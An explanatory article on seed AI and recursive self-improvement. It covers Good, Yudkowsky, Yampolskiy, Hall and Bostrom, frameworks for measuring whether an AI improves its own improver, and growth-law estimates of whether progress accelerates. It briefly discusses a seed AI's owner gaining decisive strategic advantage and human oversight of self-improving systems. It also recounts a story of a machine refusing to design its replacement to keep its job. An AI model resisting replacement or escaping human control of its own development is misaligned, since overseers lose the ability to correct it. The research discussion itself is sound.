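# Seed AI: whether an AI, or a group of AI systems, could design its own more capable successors

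## What a seed AI is and where the idea came from

A seed AI is an AI that can improve the design of AI well enough that its improvements help produce further improvements. This would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to an AI system makes it better at making the next one. A system's successor is the next system produced, whether a modified copy or a new design. Researchers have discussed the idea since the early 1960s. Much of the interest comes from the possibility that human researchers would no longer set the pace at which AI improves.

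### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition, often dropped from later quotations, that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

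Three years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched a more concrete version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This machine is closer to a seed AI than the 1965 one because it starts with talent but still has to be taught, whereas the 1965 machine already surpasses every human mind.

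Good also answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he offered little support for this guess about the gap between ordinary and superhuman ability.

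The argument has two larger gaps. First, it does not establish how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it, and an explosion requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. Second, design requires experiments, which take time and equipment however clever the designer is. Good himself expected engineers to find the right parameters for the first machine by successive approximation, using both experiment and theory. Good's dates were also wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay, and in the later one he called the machine's arrival within the twentieth century "more probable than not". These errors suggest that Good underestimated the difficulty more than they weaken the argument, which does not depend on when the first machine arrives.

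Others had similar ideas at about the same time. In his survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) quotes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to program a child's mind and educate it, and Marvin Minsky's expectation that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would start a rapid evolutionary process. John von Neumann wrote that there is a critical level of complexity below which machines that build machines produce degenerate offspring, and above which each can produce machines more complex and more capable than itself.

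### The term and its definitions

The name came later. On 24 November 1999, a contributor to an internet mailing list dismissed talk of "seed AI" becoming humanity's nemesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* that he had invented the term and was not worried about that either. He described a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to become more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology.

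Two days later, in *Re: seed AI* (1999), Yudkowsky said that he had published the term more than eight months earlier, and acknowledged that artificial life researchers might have reinvented it with another meaning. The same correspondent had asked how anyone would make a program "understand", which was a fair question because the definition depends heavily on that word. Many programs alter code without understanding it in any useful sense, such as compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions.

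Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defining a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Most of the paper deals with how to build a general intelligence in the first place. A seed AI needs some intelligence before it can improve itself, so recursive self-improvement is, in Yudkowsky's words, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". At first the AI could work only on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures supplied by its programmers, who would do nearly all the improving. As it reworked more of its components, it would become partly responsible for its own abilities, so a gain in general intelligence could lead it to rework those components again.

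Popular versions leave out some of this caution. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, describes a seed AI as a program that would probably start with minimal intelligence and evolve to human level or beyond over many iterations, without human intervention. That comes close to the shortcut the 2002 paper warned against.

The 2002 definition of seed AI depends on what the designers intended. Seed AI can also be defined by its effect, as a system whose improvements to AI help produce further improvements. This definition includes systems whose makers never planned for them to modify themselves. The difference matters today because a general-purpose programming assistant could become a seed AI under the second definition by getting good enough at AI research.

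### Weak and strong self-improvement

Many processes speed themselves up. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper divides such a process into an improver and the content it works on, and distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows, and each addition makes further additions easier. In strong self-improvement, the additions also make the improver better.

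Both of his examples of the weak kind come from human history. In hominid evolution, natural selection was the improver and the gene pool was the content. Adaptations for intelligence and language made new designs possible and tended to increase the selection pressure for more such adaptations. Development therefore accelerated, but natural selection itself did not become smarter. In human culture, the brain is the improver and knowledge is the content. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, and the stock of it has grown roughly exponentially, but brains have hardly changed since modern humans appeared. Learning calculus lets someone do more mathematics without changing the basic design of their brain.

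Yudkowsky concluded that the historical curves do not settle whether a seed AI would progress slower or faster than exponentially. He argued that culture grew exponentially because a constant and already powerful force acted on it. A seed AI would begin with a weak improver that gets stronger, so its early progress could be slower than exponential and its later progress faster.

In an exchange in February 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished a brain that learns new ways of thinking on top of fixed low-level mechanisms from one that could insert new neurotransmitters and one that could replace its neurons with other structures. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, classed the first as weak self-improvement, which he equated with learning, and the other two as strong self-improvement.

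For the strong kind of self-improvement, Yampolskiy requires that a system "gets better at getting better". Running a program on itself is not enough. In his example, an optimising compiler that processes its own source code might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% more on the second, but after a few more passes the gain falls to zero. He also doesn't count buying more memory, though he would count engineering a faster type of memory.

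### Human-level AI, superintelligence and machine learning

Human-level AI would match people across a broad range of tasks, but a seed AI only needs to be good at improving AI and to have whatever general ability that requires. Yampolskiy guesses that the minimum is about human level but does not rule out something lower. He also notes that human level might not be enough, since people carry their own source code, DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. This comparison somewhat understates what an AI would have to work with, because engineers wrote down how they built their systems and no such record exists for the brain.

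A seed AI is distinct from a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, which it might produce. In 1965, Good started with a superhuman machine and argued that it could design better machines. The seed AI idea starts with improvement that could lead to a superhuman machine, so it applies earlier, to systems that people might build directly.

Ordinary machine learning falls short of a seed AI for another reason: the system learns only by the method its programmers gave it. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved with practice, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, adjusted itself in response to its errors. But the architectures and learning algorithms of these systems stayed fixed, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey co-written by the self-improvement pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber.

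### What there is to rewrite in a present-day AI system

Most of a current AI system's ability comes from a foundation model, a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the network text or practice tasks and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the results. People don't write the weights by hand and can't read them the way they read a program. In 1999, it was natural to picture an AI as a program whose intelligence lay in its code.

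A foundation model on its own turns an input into an output and then stops. To make an agent of it, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, engineers surround it with a scaffold (also called a harness), which consists of instructions, memory, tools and the code that decides what happens next. Ren and colleagues write the agent at time t as a pair,

A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)),

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. A step of self-improvement has two parts. The agent first runs on some tasks, which yields a signal such as test results, critiques or proposed edits. An update rule then turns the signal into a lasting change to θ or Σ. Notes that the agent keeps during one task and then discards do not count. The step comes closest to Yudkowsky's strong kind when the change reaches the improving procedure itself, for instance when an agent stores a routine for editing its own scaffold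 and later improves that routine.

"Rewriting source code" now covers several activities. An agent can edit its scaffold, which is ordinary text and code. It can generate data or practice tasks from which a training program computes new weights. It can also change the training method or the network's architecture, which affects how a successor is built but leaves the agent itself unchanged. Yampolskiy noted that if each generation replaces most of the code, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggested describing such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

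These activities probably differ in how much they can improve a system. Edits to the scaffold require few resources and are easy to reverse. According to *SIA* (2026), which presents a system that updates both scaffold and weights, scaffold edits mostly fix software engineering problems such as parsing and retries, and rarely produce reasoning that the underlying model could not have produced with some prompt. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that, for given weights W, the best scaffold the model can construct reaches quality V\*(W), so unbounded improvement requires raising V\*(W) through new weights or a new architecture. The paper also cautions that frozen weights do not prove progress will level off soon, because the range of scaffolds the model can construct may still be expanding.

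A system that changes itself needs some way to determine whether each change is an improvement. In July 1999, in a thread preserved in *Re: Seed AI* (1999), a correspondent of Yudkowsky's argued that an AI optimising its own code needs a definition of "optimal" that comes from outside the code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, organise a survey of 1,250 papers around the same point. They call improvement against a fixed external evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, bounded self-refinement. Open-ended recursive self-improvement would also change the standard or the process of improvement itself, with no fixed external evaluator. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. This distinction is independent of the one between weak and strong self-improvement. For example, an AI that keeps designing better AI researchers, all graded on tests that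 people wrote, would be improving strongly but within bounds.

News coverage can hide these differences by using terms more loosely. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems building, testing and improving themselves, which could cover almost any change, even an edit to a prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term more strictly. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the company means an AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and holds that AI has not reached this point and will not inevitably reach it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes a timeline of the company's own work, which starts with people writing code and moves through chatbots and coding agents to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The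 last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?".

### Three separate claims

Discussions of seed AI often run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

A seed AI is possible only if a system can intentionally invent a more capable one. Yampolskiy called whether a system of any capability can do this the fundamental open problem of the field. In 2015 he knew of no working example of recursively self-improving software.

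A collective, meaning a set of AI systems that exchange work and results, could also be a seed AI or build one. Good supposed in a 1962 essay that machines would communicate so as to act as a single machine, and remarked that with tight enough links it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Yudkowsky was more doubtful in a 2002 paper about the benefit of numbers. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Many modest systems might do what one cannot if AI research resembles the first comparison, but adding more of them will not help if it resembles the second.

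The remaining claim is that the first seed AI would determine who holds power and which goals later systems have. On power, the usual argument is that the seed AI's owner would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Good's phrase about the last invention does not imply this, since it concerns humanity as a whole and not a race between rivals. In 1962 he imagined that the first two machines might appear in America and Russia, confer by satellite and decide to join into one. The owner might not gain such a lead if the seed AI improved so slowly that competitors caught up, or if several appeared within the same few months. If the seed AI were a collective whose members belonged to many different owners, it would be unclear who had the lead.

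## What an AI must be able to do to improve AI design

Improving an AI involves six kinds of work: finding a weakness, proposing a change, implementing it, testing it, judging whether the gain is real, and choosing what to try next. An AI that could do only some of this work would still help its developers, but progress would stop whenever people stopped doing the rest.

Suppose a company spends $10 million on computing each time it trains a foundation model, and its AI system finds a way to train an equally good model for $5 million. AI systems already attempt this kind of work. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, describes one called InfraRSI. It adjusts the settings and code of training runs spread over many machines, learns from how its changes perform, and applies what it learns to other hardware.

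### The steps of the work

To find a weakness, the company's AI might measure how the processors spend their time and discover that they wait for data from one another 40% of the time. It proposes sending the data while the next calculation runs, and writes the code to do so. If this removes all the waiting, the cost falls to $6 million. The AI then finds that a sixth of the training text nearly duplicates the rest, and dropping that text cuts the cost to $5 million. The steps depend on one another. If the processors were really waiting for a slow disk, the first proposal would save nothing, even if the AI implemented it perfectly.

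To improve AI design, an AI must be able to tell whether its changes make a model better. A full-scale test would cost millions of dollars, so the AI would probably try its changes on small models first, but some changes that help small models do little for large ones. Good test scores can also be misleading. Training starts from random weights, so a cheaper new model might match the old one by luck. It might also have lost an ability that few test questions cover. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on self-improving robots, warns that an acceptable average can hide the loss of an essential skill.

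The AI then has to decide whether to look for more savings or work on something else, and which version of the system to build on. The version with the best score isn't always the best starting point. Work on a system called HGM, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that an agent's current score can be out of line with how productive its descendants turn out to be.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round of self-improvement as

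A(t+1) = R(A(t), F(P(A(t)))),

where A(t) is the current system. P produces a candidate change, which covers finding the weakness, proposing a remedy and implementing it. F assesses the candidate and returns it with feedback, such as test results or a written critique. R decides what to keep. Because A(t+1) carries out the next round, a change that survives can affect how the system produces later candidates. The full formula also contains nine settings, among them which parts of the system may change, where the feedback comes from and what counts as good enough to keep. These settings stay the same from round to round, so much of the choice of what to work on lies outside the loop, with whoever fixed them.

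Current systems do some of these steps more independently than others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a foundation model for mathematics and search, rates the autonomy of AI in each part of research and development from 1 to 5. Experimentation and deployment reach 4, where AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people define. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms is rated 2 and never exceeds 3, where people must still approve consequential decisions. Removing the processors' waiting time would probably be near the easy end of this scale, and inventing a learning algorithm that needs half the data would be near the hard end. The ratings measure only how independently the AI works, so a system could rate highly while producing poor results.

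Anthropic makes a similar comparison with an employee's career. The employee starts by carrying out tasks that someone else specified, later receives a goal and designs the approach, and eventually decides which problems are worth working on. In summer 2026, a researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI still fell short in two respects: people decided which part of the code it should improve, and it was not good enough at evaluating its own results. Poor evaluation is probably the more serious shortcoming for a seed AI, because an AI that accepts a false gain builds the next round of improvement on a mistake, whereas relying on people to choose the problems only delays improvement.

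### How an AI could start with partial ability

An AI doesn't need to master all of this before it can contribute to its own design. Yudkowsky traced a seed AI's development along three lines: how well it understands code, whether its improvements are sparse or recursive, and whether its programmers or the AI drive development. In the training example, a beginner might speed up one function without knowing what it is for, while a more advanced system would know why the training program needs that function and might replace it. Improvement would be sparse if the AI found one saving and then waited for someone to set up the next problem, and recursive if the saving helped to produce an AI that was better at finding the next one.

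Progress along one of these lines does not guarantee progress along the others. A programming assistant can understand code very well and still do nothing until an engineer gives it a task.

Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to follow from intelligence because designing a mind is itself a use of intelligence. An AI with even primitive intelligence can use it to build more. Human evolution had no such help, because most of the brain's machinery developed before general intelligence did. Evolution also keeps a change only if it gives an immediate advantage, whereas a designer can plan several changes to work together. Suppose that a new format for an AI's training data and new code to read it would together save $1 million, but either one alone would break the training run. A program that tested one edit at a time and kept only the helpful ones would reject both.

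For the same reason, Yudkowsky warned that self-improvement is not an easy route to intelligence, because a system needs some intelligence before it can improve itself. He thought even a primitive general intelligence would need many specialised subsystems working together, and he blamed much of AI's earlier failure on the search for a single simple principle. Foundation models have weakened this part of his argument, because a fairly uniform network trained on a great deal of text has acquired broad abilities without engineers designing a subsystem for each. But they support his claim that some intelligence must come first, since people built and trained them by ordinary means before they became useful for AI research.

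### Who controls the process, and what it changes

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap that ranks AI systems by how much of their own improvement they control. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* links the roadmap to the rising cost of developing advanced models, which the researchers hope recursive self-improvement could reduce.

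The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the five levels. At Level 1, the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. For example, engineers would specify a new way of sending data between processors, and the AI would write the code. At Level 2, the AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also decides what the model learns next, including which text to drop from the training data. At Level 4, it also decides how the model adapts after release. At Level 5, the AI can redesign the improvement process itself. For example, it might replace its method of testing ideas on small models with one that better predicts results at full scale.

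The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. A paper may be at Level 5 because its system can change the improvement process, even if the changes didn't help much. The researchers consider sustained gains over successive generations of models an open problem. They expect coding to be the clearest route because tests give immediate feedback on a change to software, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. The training run falls between these, since the AI can test its code in seconds but must train a model to learn whether the model is still as good.

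At Level 5, people can still set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. The levels also don't directly indicate the size of the gain. An AI at Level 1 could halve the cost of training by following good instructions, while one at Level 5 could redesign its methods and make them worse. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which presents a system that builds reusable skills for robots and similar agents, uses the levels cautiously. It places its system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

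Liu and colleagues separate two questions that a single ladder tends to combine, namely what improves and who drives the improvement. What improves can be an output, the foundation model, the scaffold, the environment in which the system works and learns, or the improver. By the improver they mean the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The feedback that drives improvement can come from people, from the results of tasks, or from AI judges, and the method of producing feedback can itself evolve. They write a step as

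X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)),

where X is the thing being changed, Φ is the feedback and I is the improver. In weak self-improvement, I stays the same. For Liu and colleagues, recursive self-improvement requires that X sometimes be the improver, and that later rounds use the revised version.

On this account, the $5 million training program is only an output. The AI that wrote it is unchanged and may be no better at finding the next saving. If the AI stores its method of diagnosing idle processors for later use, its scaffold has improved. If the company uses the program to train a better foundation model and installs that model in the AI, the foundation model has improved. The improver changes when the AI revises how it comes up with ideas, tests them or chooses among them. A better foundation model may also make the AI a better improver, but someone has to test whether it does.

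### Telling a better improver from a better product

Self-modification does not always improve a system, and even when it does, the system may not get better at making further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yampolskiy's classification, which ranges from programs that only modify their own code, such as viruses that keep rewriting themselves, to strong self-improvement. The paper concluded in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the highest level.

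The basic test is to give the old and the new version of the AI the same job. Both start from the same $10 million training program, with the same computing power, time and human help, and each tries to reduce the cost. The researchers then measure the results on training runs that neither version used while developing its changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* states the comparison formally. If x is the common starting point, U(φ, x) is what the improver φ makes of it within a fixed budget, and J is a score on independent tests, then the gain from φ is

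G(φ) = J(U(φ, x)) − J(x),

and the advantage of a revised improver φ′ over the original is

ΔG = E[G(φ′) − G(φ)],

where E is the average over repeated runs, tasks and starting points. Let each million dollars of savings count as one point. If the old version reduces the cost to $8 million and the new one to $6 million, their gains are 2 and 4, and ΔG is 2.

Starting both versions from the same program keeps the company from underrating or overrating the new one. If the new version started from the $5 million program and cut the cost to $4 million, it would save less than the old version did from $10 million, perhaps because the easy savings were already gone. Cheaper training also lets the company run twice as many experiments for the same money, so even an unchanged AI might now find improvements faster. That speedup would not show whether the AI had become better at research.

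ΔG can also be positive when both versions make the program worse. If the old version raised the cost to $12 million and the new one raised it to $11 million, ΔG would be 1, so researchers should also report each version's gain separately. They should count failed attempts and the resources used to create the new improver. They should also set separate limits on computing, human time and other resources, because under a combined limit a version may use less of one but more of another. To find the source of an advantage, they can first give both versions the same evidence and see which uses it better. They can then let each version collect its own evidence, since running informative experiments is part of being a good improver.

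Even a clear advantage would not show that the AI had improved itself, because engineers might have replaced it with a better system from another company. The records have to show that the AI produced the revised improver, passed it on and used it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that recursion requires the improved improver to be able to improve itself. Its test revises the updated improver twice, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. The version revised with the new knowledge must outperform both the other version and the improver it came from. In the training example, what the AI learned from the first savings would have to help it write a better research method for itself, not just find more savings.

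Few experiments have made comparisons of this kind, and their results are mixed. The most favourable comparison that Liu and colleagues report involves a system called MetaRSI-v1. Starting from the same system and with matched budgets, it gained 7.2 points in its second round with an updated improver and 4.9 without the update. After five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. Gains per round shrank in both cases, so the better improver raised the results but did not make progress accelerate. The researchers counted the resources used for the update separately, and these figures alone do not show whether the update was worthwhile.

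AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites an inner research agent, tested whether success at research carries over to improving other research agents. One of the rewritten agents and the original outer agent each did the improving in three runs of 50 steps, and they reached scores of about 0.780 and 0.782 respectively. The result shows no sign that the success carried over, though three runs could easily miss a moderate difference.

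The result for a simulated robot was similar. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the robot ran on a frozen language model and could change only the text the model read, including the instructions for making changes. It improved across tasks and adopted one revision of its improvement method, but repeated runs did not establish that the revision was better. The revised method also failed a preregistered safety criterion because the robot touched the table in two test episodes, compared with none under the original method.

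An easier measure is to give an improver a fixed number of attempts from a common starting agent and record how much better the best successor performs. Liu and colleagues describe such a measure, improvement@k, and note that two improvers allowed the same number of attempts may use very different amounts of computing. Accounting for that computing could reverse the conclusion in the training example, because an AI that spent $20 million on experiments to save $5 million per run would need four runs to recover the money.

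### Whether building an equal leads to unlimited improvement

Even an AI that passed these tests might later reach a ceiling. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, used "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and asked whether human-level intelligence is enough to reach it. Suppose that people can eventually build an AI that is their equal. That AI could also build its equal, but it does not follow that it could build something better, so each successor might be only as capable as the last.

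Hall distinguished how fast an AI could work from what it could learn. Assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper at the rate he expected, he calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, yet there might still be things it could never learn. Lowering the cost of an AI would not extend what it could learn either. If an AI designed a training run that produced its equal for half the price, and that equal did the same, the company could afford many more of them. That might be worth a great deal, but none would be able to understand anything that the first could not.

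Hall gave three reasons to doubt that universality exists. First, every animal known to learn has a clear limit, and chimpanzees would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Second, decades of programs meant to keep learning had either stayed within a narrow area or stopped improving. Third, any system that learns from limited experience needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, and makes the system more likely to get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall.

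Hall also listed arguments on the other side. One concerns Ray Solomonoff's idealised method of prediction, which can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to ever better approximations, which counts against a proof that learning must stop at some fixed level. Another is that evolution continued past single-celled life, even though more complex organisms gave it a larger space of possibilities to search. Hall treated the first argument as only suggestive, and the second depends on a mechanism that he admitted nobody fully understood.

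The reply he found most compelling is based on the example of the scientific community. An individual scientist has limited memory, grows old and may become inflexible, but science as a whole has no apparent limit to what it can learn. Its members have different biases, so when most of them are wrong another may be right, as Alfred Wegener was about continental drift. This also answers the objection from inductive bias, because a community can search among biases even if each member has only one. Anyone able to build one human-level AI could build many and have them work as a scientific community does, so on this view unlimited improvement doesn't require any individual mind above the human level.

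This reply is strong because it rests on something that exists, but Hall went too far in concluding that "the universality hypothesis is true". A few centuries of science without an obvious limit do not show that there is none. Science, like the rest of human culture, is also an example of only weak self-improvement, and it does not show whether a community could keep redesigning its members' minds. The reply also depends on the members being diverse. A thousand copies of one model might share the same blind spots, and adding more copies would then do little to widen the search.

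A seed AI does not need universality. Self-improvement that stopped far above the human level could matter as much in practice as self-improvement that never stopped. Hall's argument is therefore more relevant to how far improvement could go than to whether it could start.

Hall concluded that any takeoff would be slower than others had imagined, because unlimited feedback would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. That prediction has failed, and Anthropic's AI now writes most of the company's code. Hall's other reason for expecting delay was that a theory takes time to become working software, and early versions are incomplete and full of bugs. This reason has held up better. In the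 training example, thinking of sending data during the next calculation might take a minute, but the company would still have to train a model to find out whether the idea worked.

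## When each improvement speeds up the next, and when it does not

An AI that gets better at research with every version will not necessarily progress faster and faster. The easiest improvements tend to come first, and the difficulty of finding more may grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

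rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. At first people supply nearly all the optimization power. The crossover is the point at which the system starts to supply most of it, and from then on each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives Bostrom's conclusion that the takeoff is likely to be fast (minutes to days) or medium (months or years), though he did not rule out a slow one.

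His numerical example starts with constant outside effort that doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. He then supposes that the system also contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence. When its effort equals the outside effort, intelligence grows at twice the old rate. Once intelligence has doubled from that point, the total effort is three times the outside effort, and after ten doublings it is more than a thousand times. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and intelligence rises without limit as the 18-month mark approaches. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic.

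This result depends on recalcitrance falling. If recalcitrance were constant and a system worked on itself in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence would grow only exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time.

Readers who discussed the chapter on LessWrong found it too qualitative. One commenter in *Superintelligence 6* asked how much optimization power would grow and where the crossover lies, because a single project could outgrow the rest of the world only if one of the two were unusual. Another doubted that a new human-level AI could make quick gains by reading the internet or buying more hardware, because its developers would probably have used both already. That objection has held up well, since foundation models were trained on much of the internet before they were of any use for AI research.

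### The growth law

Economists have a version of the ratio that is easier to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace it to a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same result takes half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β),

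where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra effort buys. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If they partly duplicate each other's work, λ is lower, and with λ = 0.7 twice as many researchers produce only 1.6 times the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can achieve.

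If a fixed number of people did all the research and β = 1, a first doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that took 24 months and then one that took 48. In practice, AI companies have kept progress going by hiring more researchers and buying more computers.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Writing R = kA, where k is another constant, and substituting gives

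growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β).

Whether growth speeds up depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If r equals 1, A drops out and growth is exponential, at a constant rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down as A rises.

The same ratio can be estimated from history. A grows steadily only if the rise in R^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β). If R doubles, R^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so A must have risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings. When research effort doubles at regular intervals, so does its cumulative total, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI does the research, each doubling of A provides one doubling of R, which supports r further doublings of A.

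The step R = kA is simplest when software progress makes AI cheaper to run. Some progress instead makes AI more capable. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that in this case the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could be too pessimistic, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

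### Two worked cases

Let β = 1 and let the first doubling take 12 months. If λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The doublings last 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and this infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. If λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

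| Gain in efficiency | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (1 doubling) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 46 months | 60 months | 95 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 70 months | 120 months | 363 months |
| About 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 87 months | 240 months | 3,271 months |

The cases differ by a factor of two after five doublings and almost 40 after twenty. Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 therefore affects where the process ends much more than it affects the first few years.

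No real process could complete infinitely many doublings in 93 months. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They also note that economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates considered here.

A burst of fast progress is also possible when r is below 1, because research effort could jump when AI takes over from human researchers. If effort rose tenfold at once, then with λ = 0.7 the growth rate would rise fivefold, and a thousandfold gain would take 73 months instead of 363. That is nearly as fast as the accelerating case without a jump, even though progress would be slowing the whole time.

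### Estimates of r

Most estimates of r compare how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1. Their measure of effort combines researchers with computing power for experiments and for running AI. They take the growth in efficiency from a 2024 estimate, but they also list other estimates that would give different values of r. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, as one study found for the initial training of the largest models, r would be about 0.8. If it grew 10-fold a year, as a 2026 estimate covering all stages of development suggests, r would be about 2.1. Uncertainty about past progress alone could therefore put r above or below 1.

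Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each field. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues report, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes a slowdown. Counting authors can also mislead, because a narrow definition of a field leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas it uses, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise.

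Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the growth rate would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks. This calculation does not account for any shortage of computing power or data.

Progress accelerates or not depending on r, the ratio of λ to β, but the pace of any acceleration depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the growth rate, which is surprising if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.7 and the same r, β would be about 0.5 and each doubling would take 87% as long as the last. After 25 months the growth rate would be 3.4 times as high, rather than 10 times.

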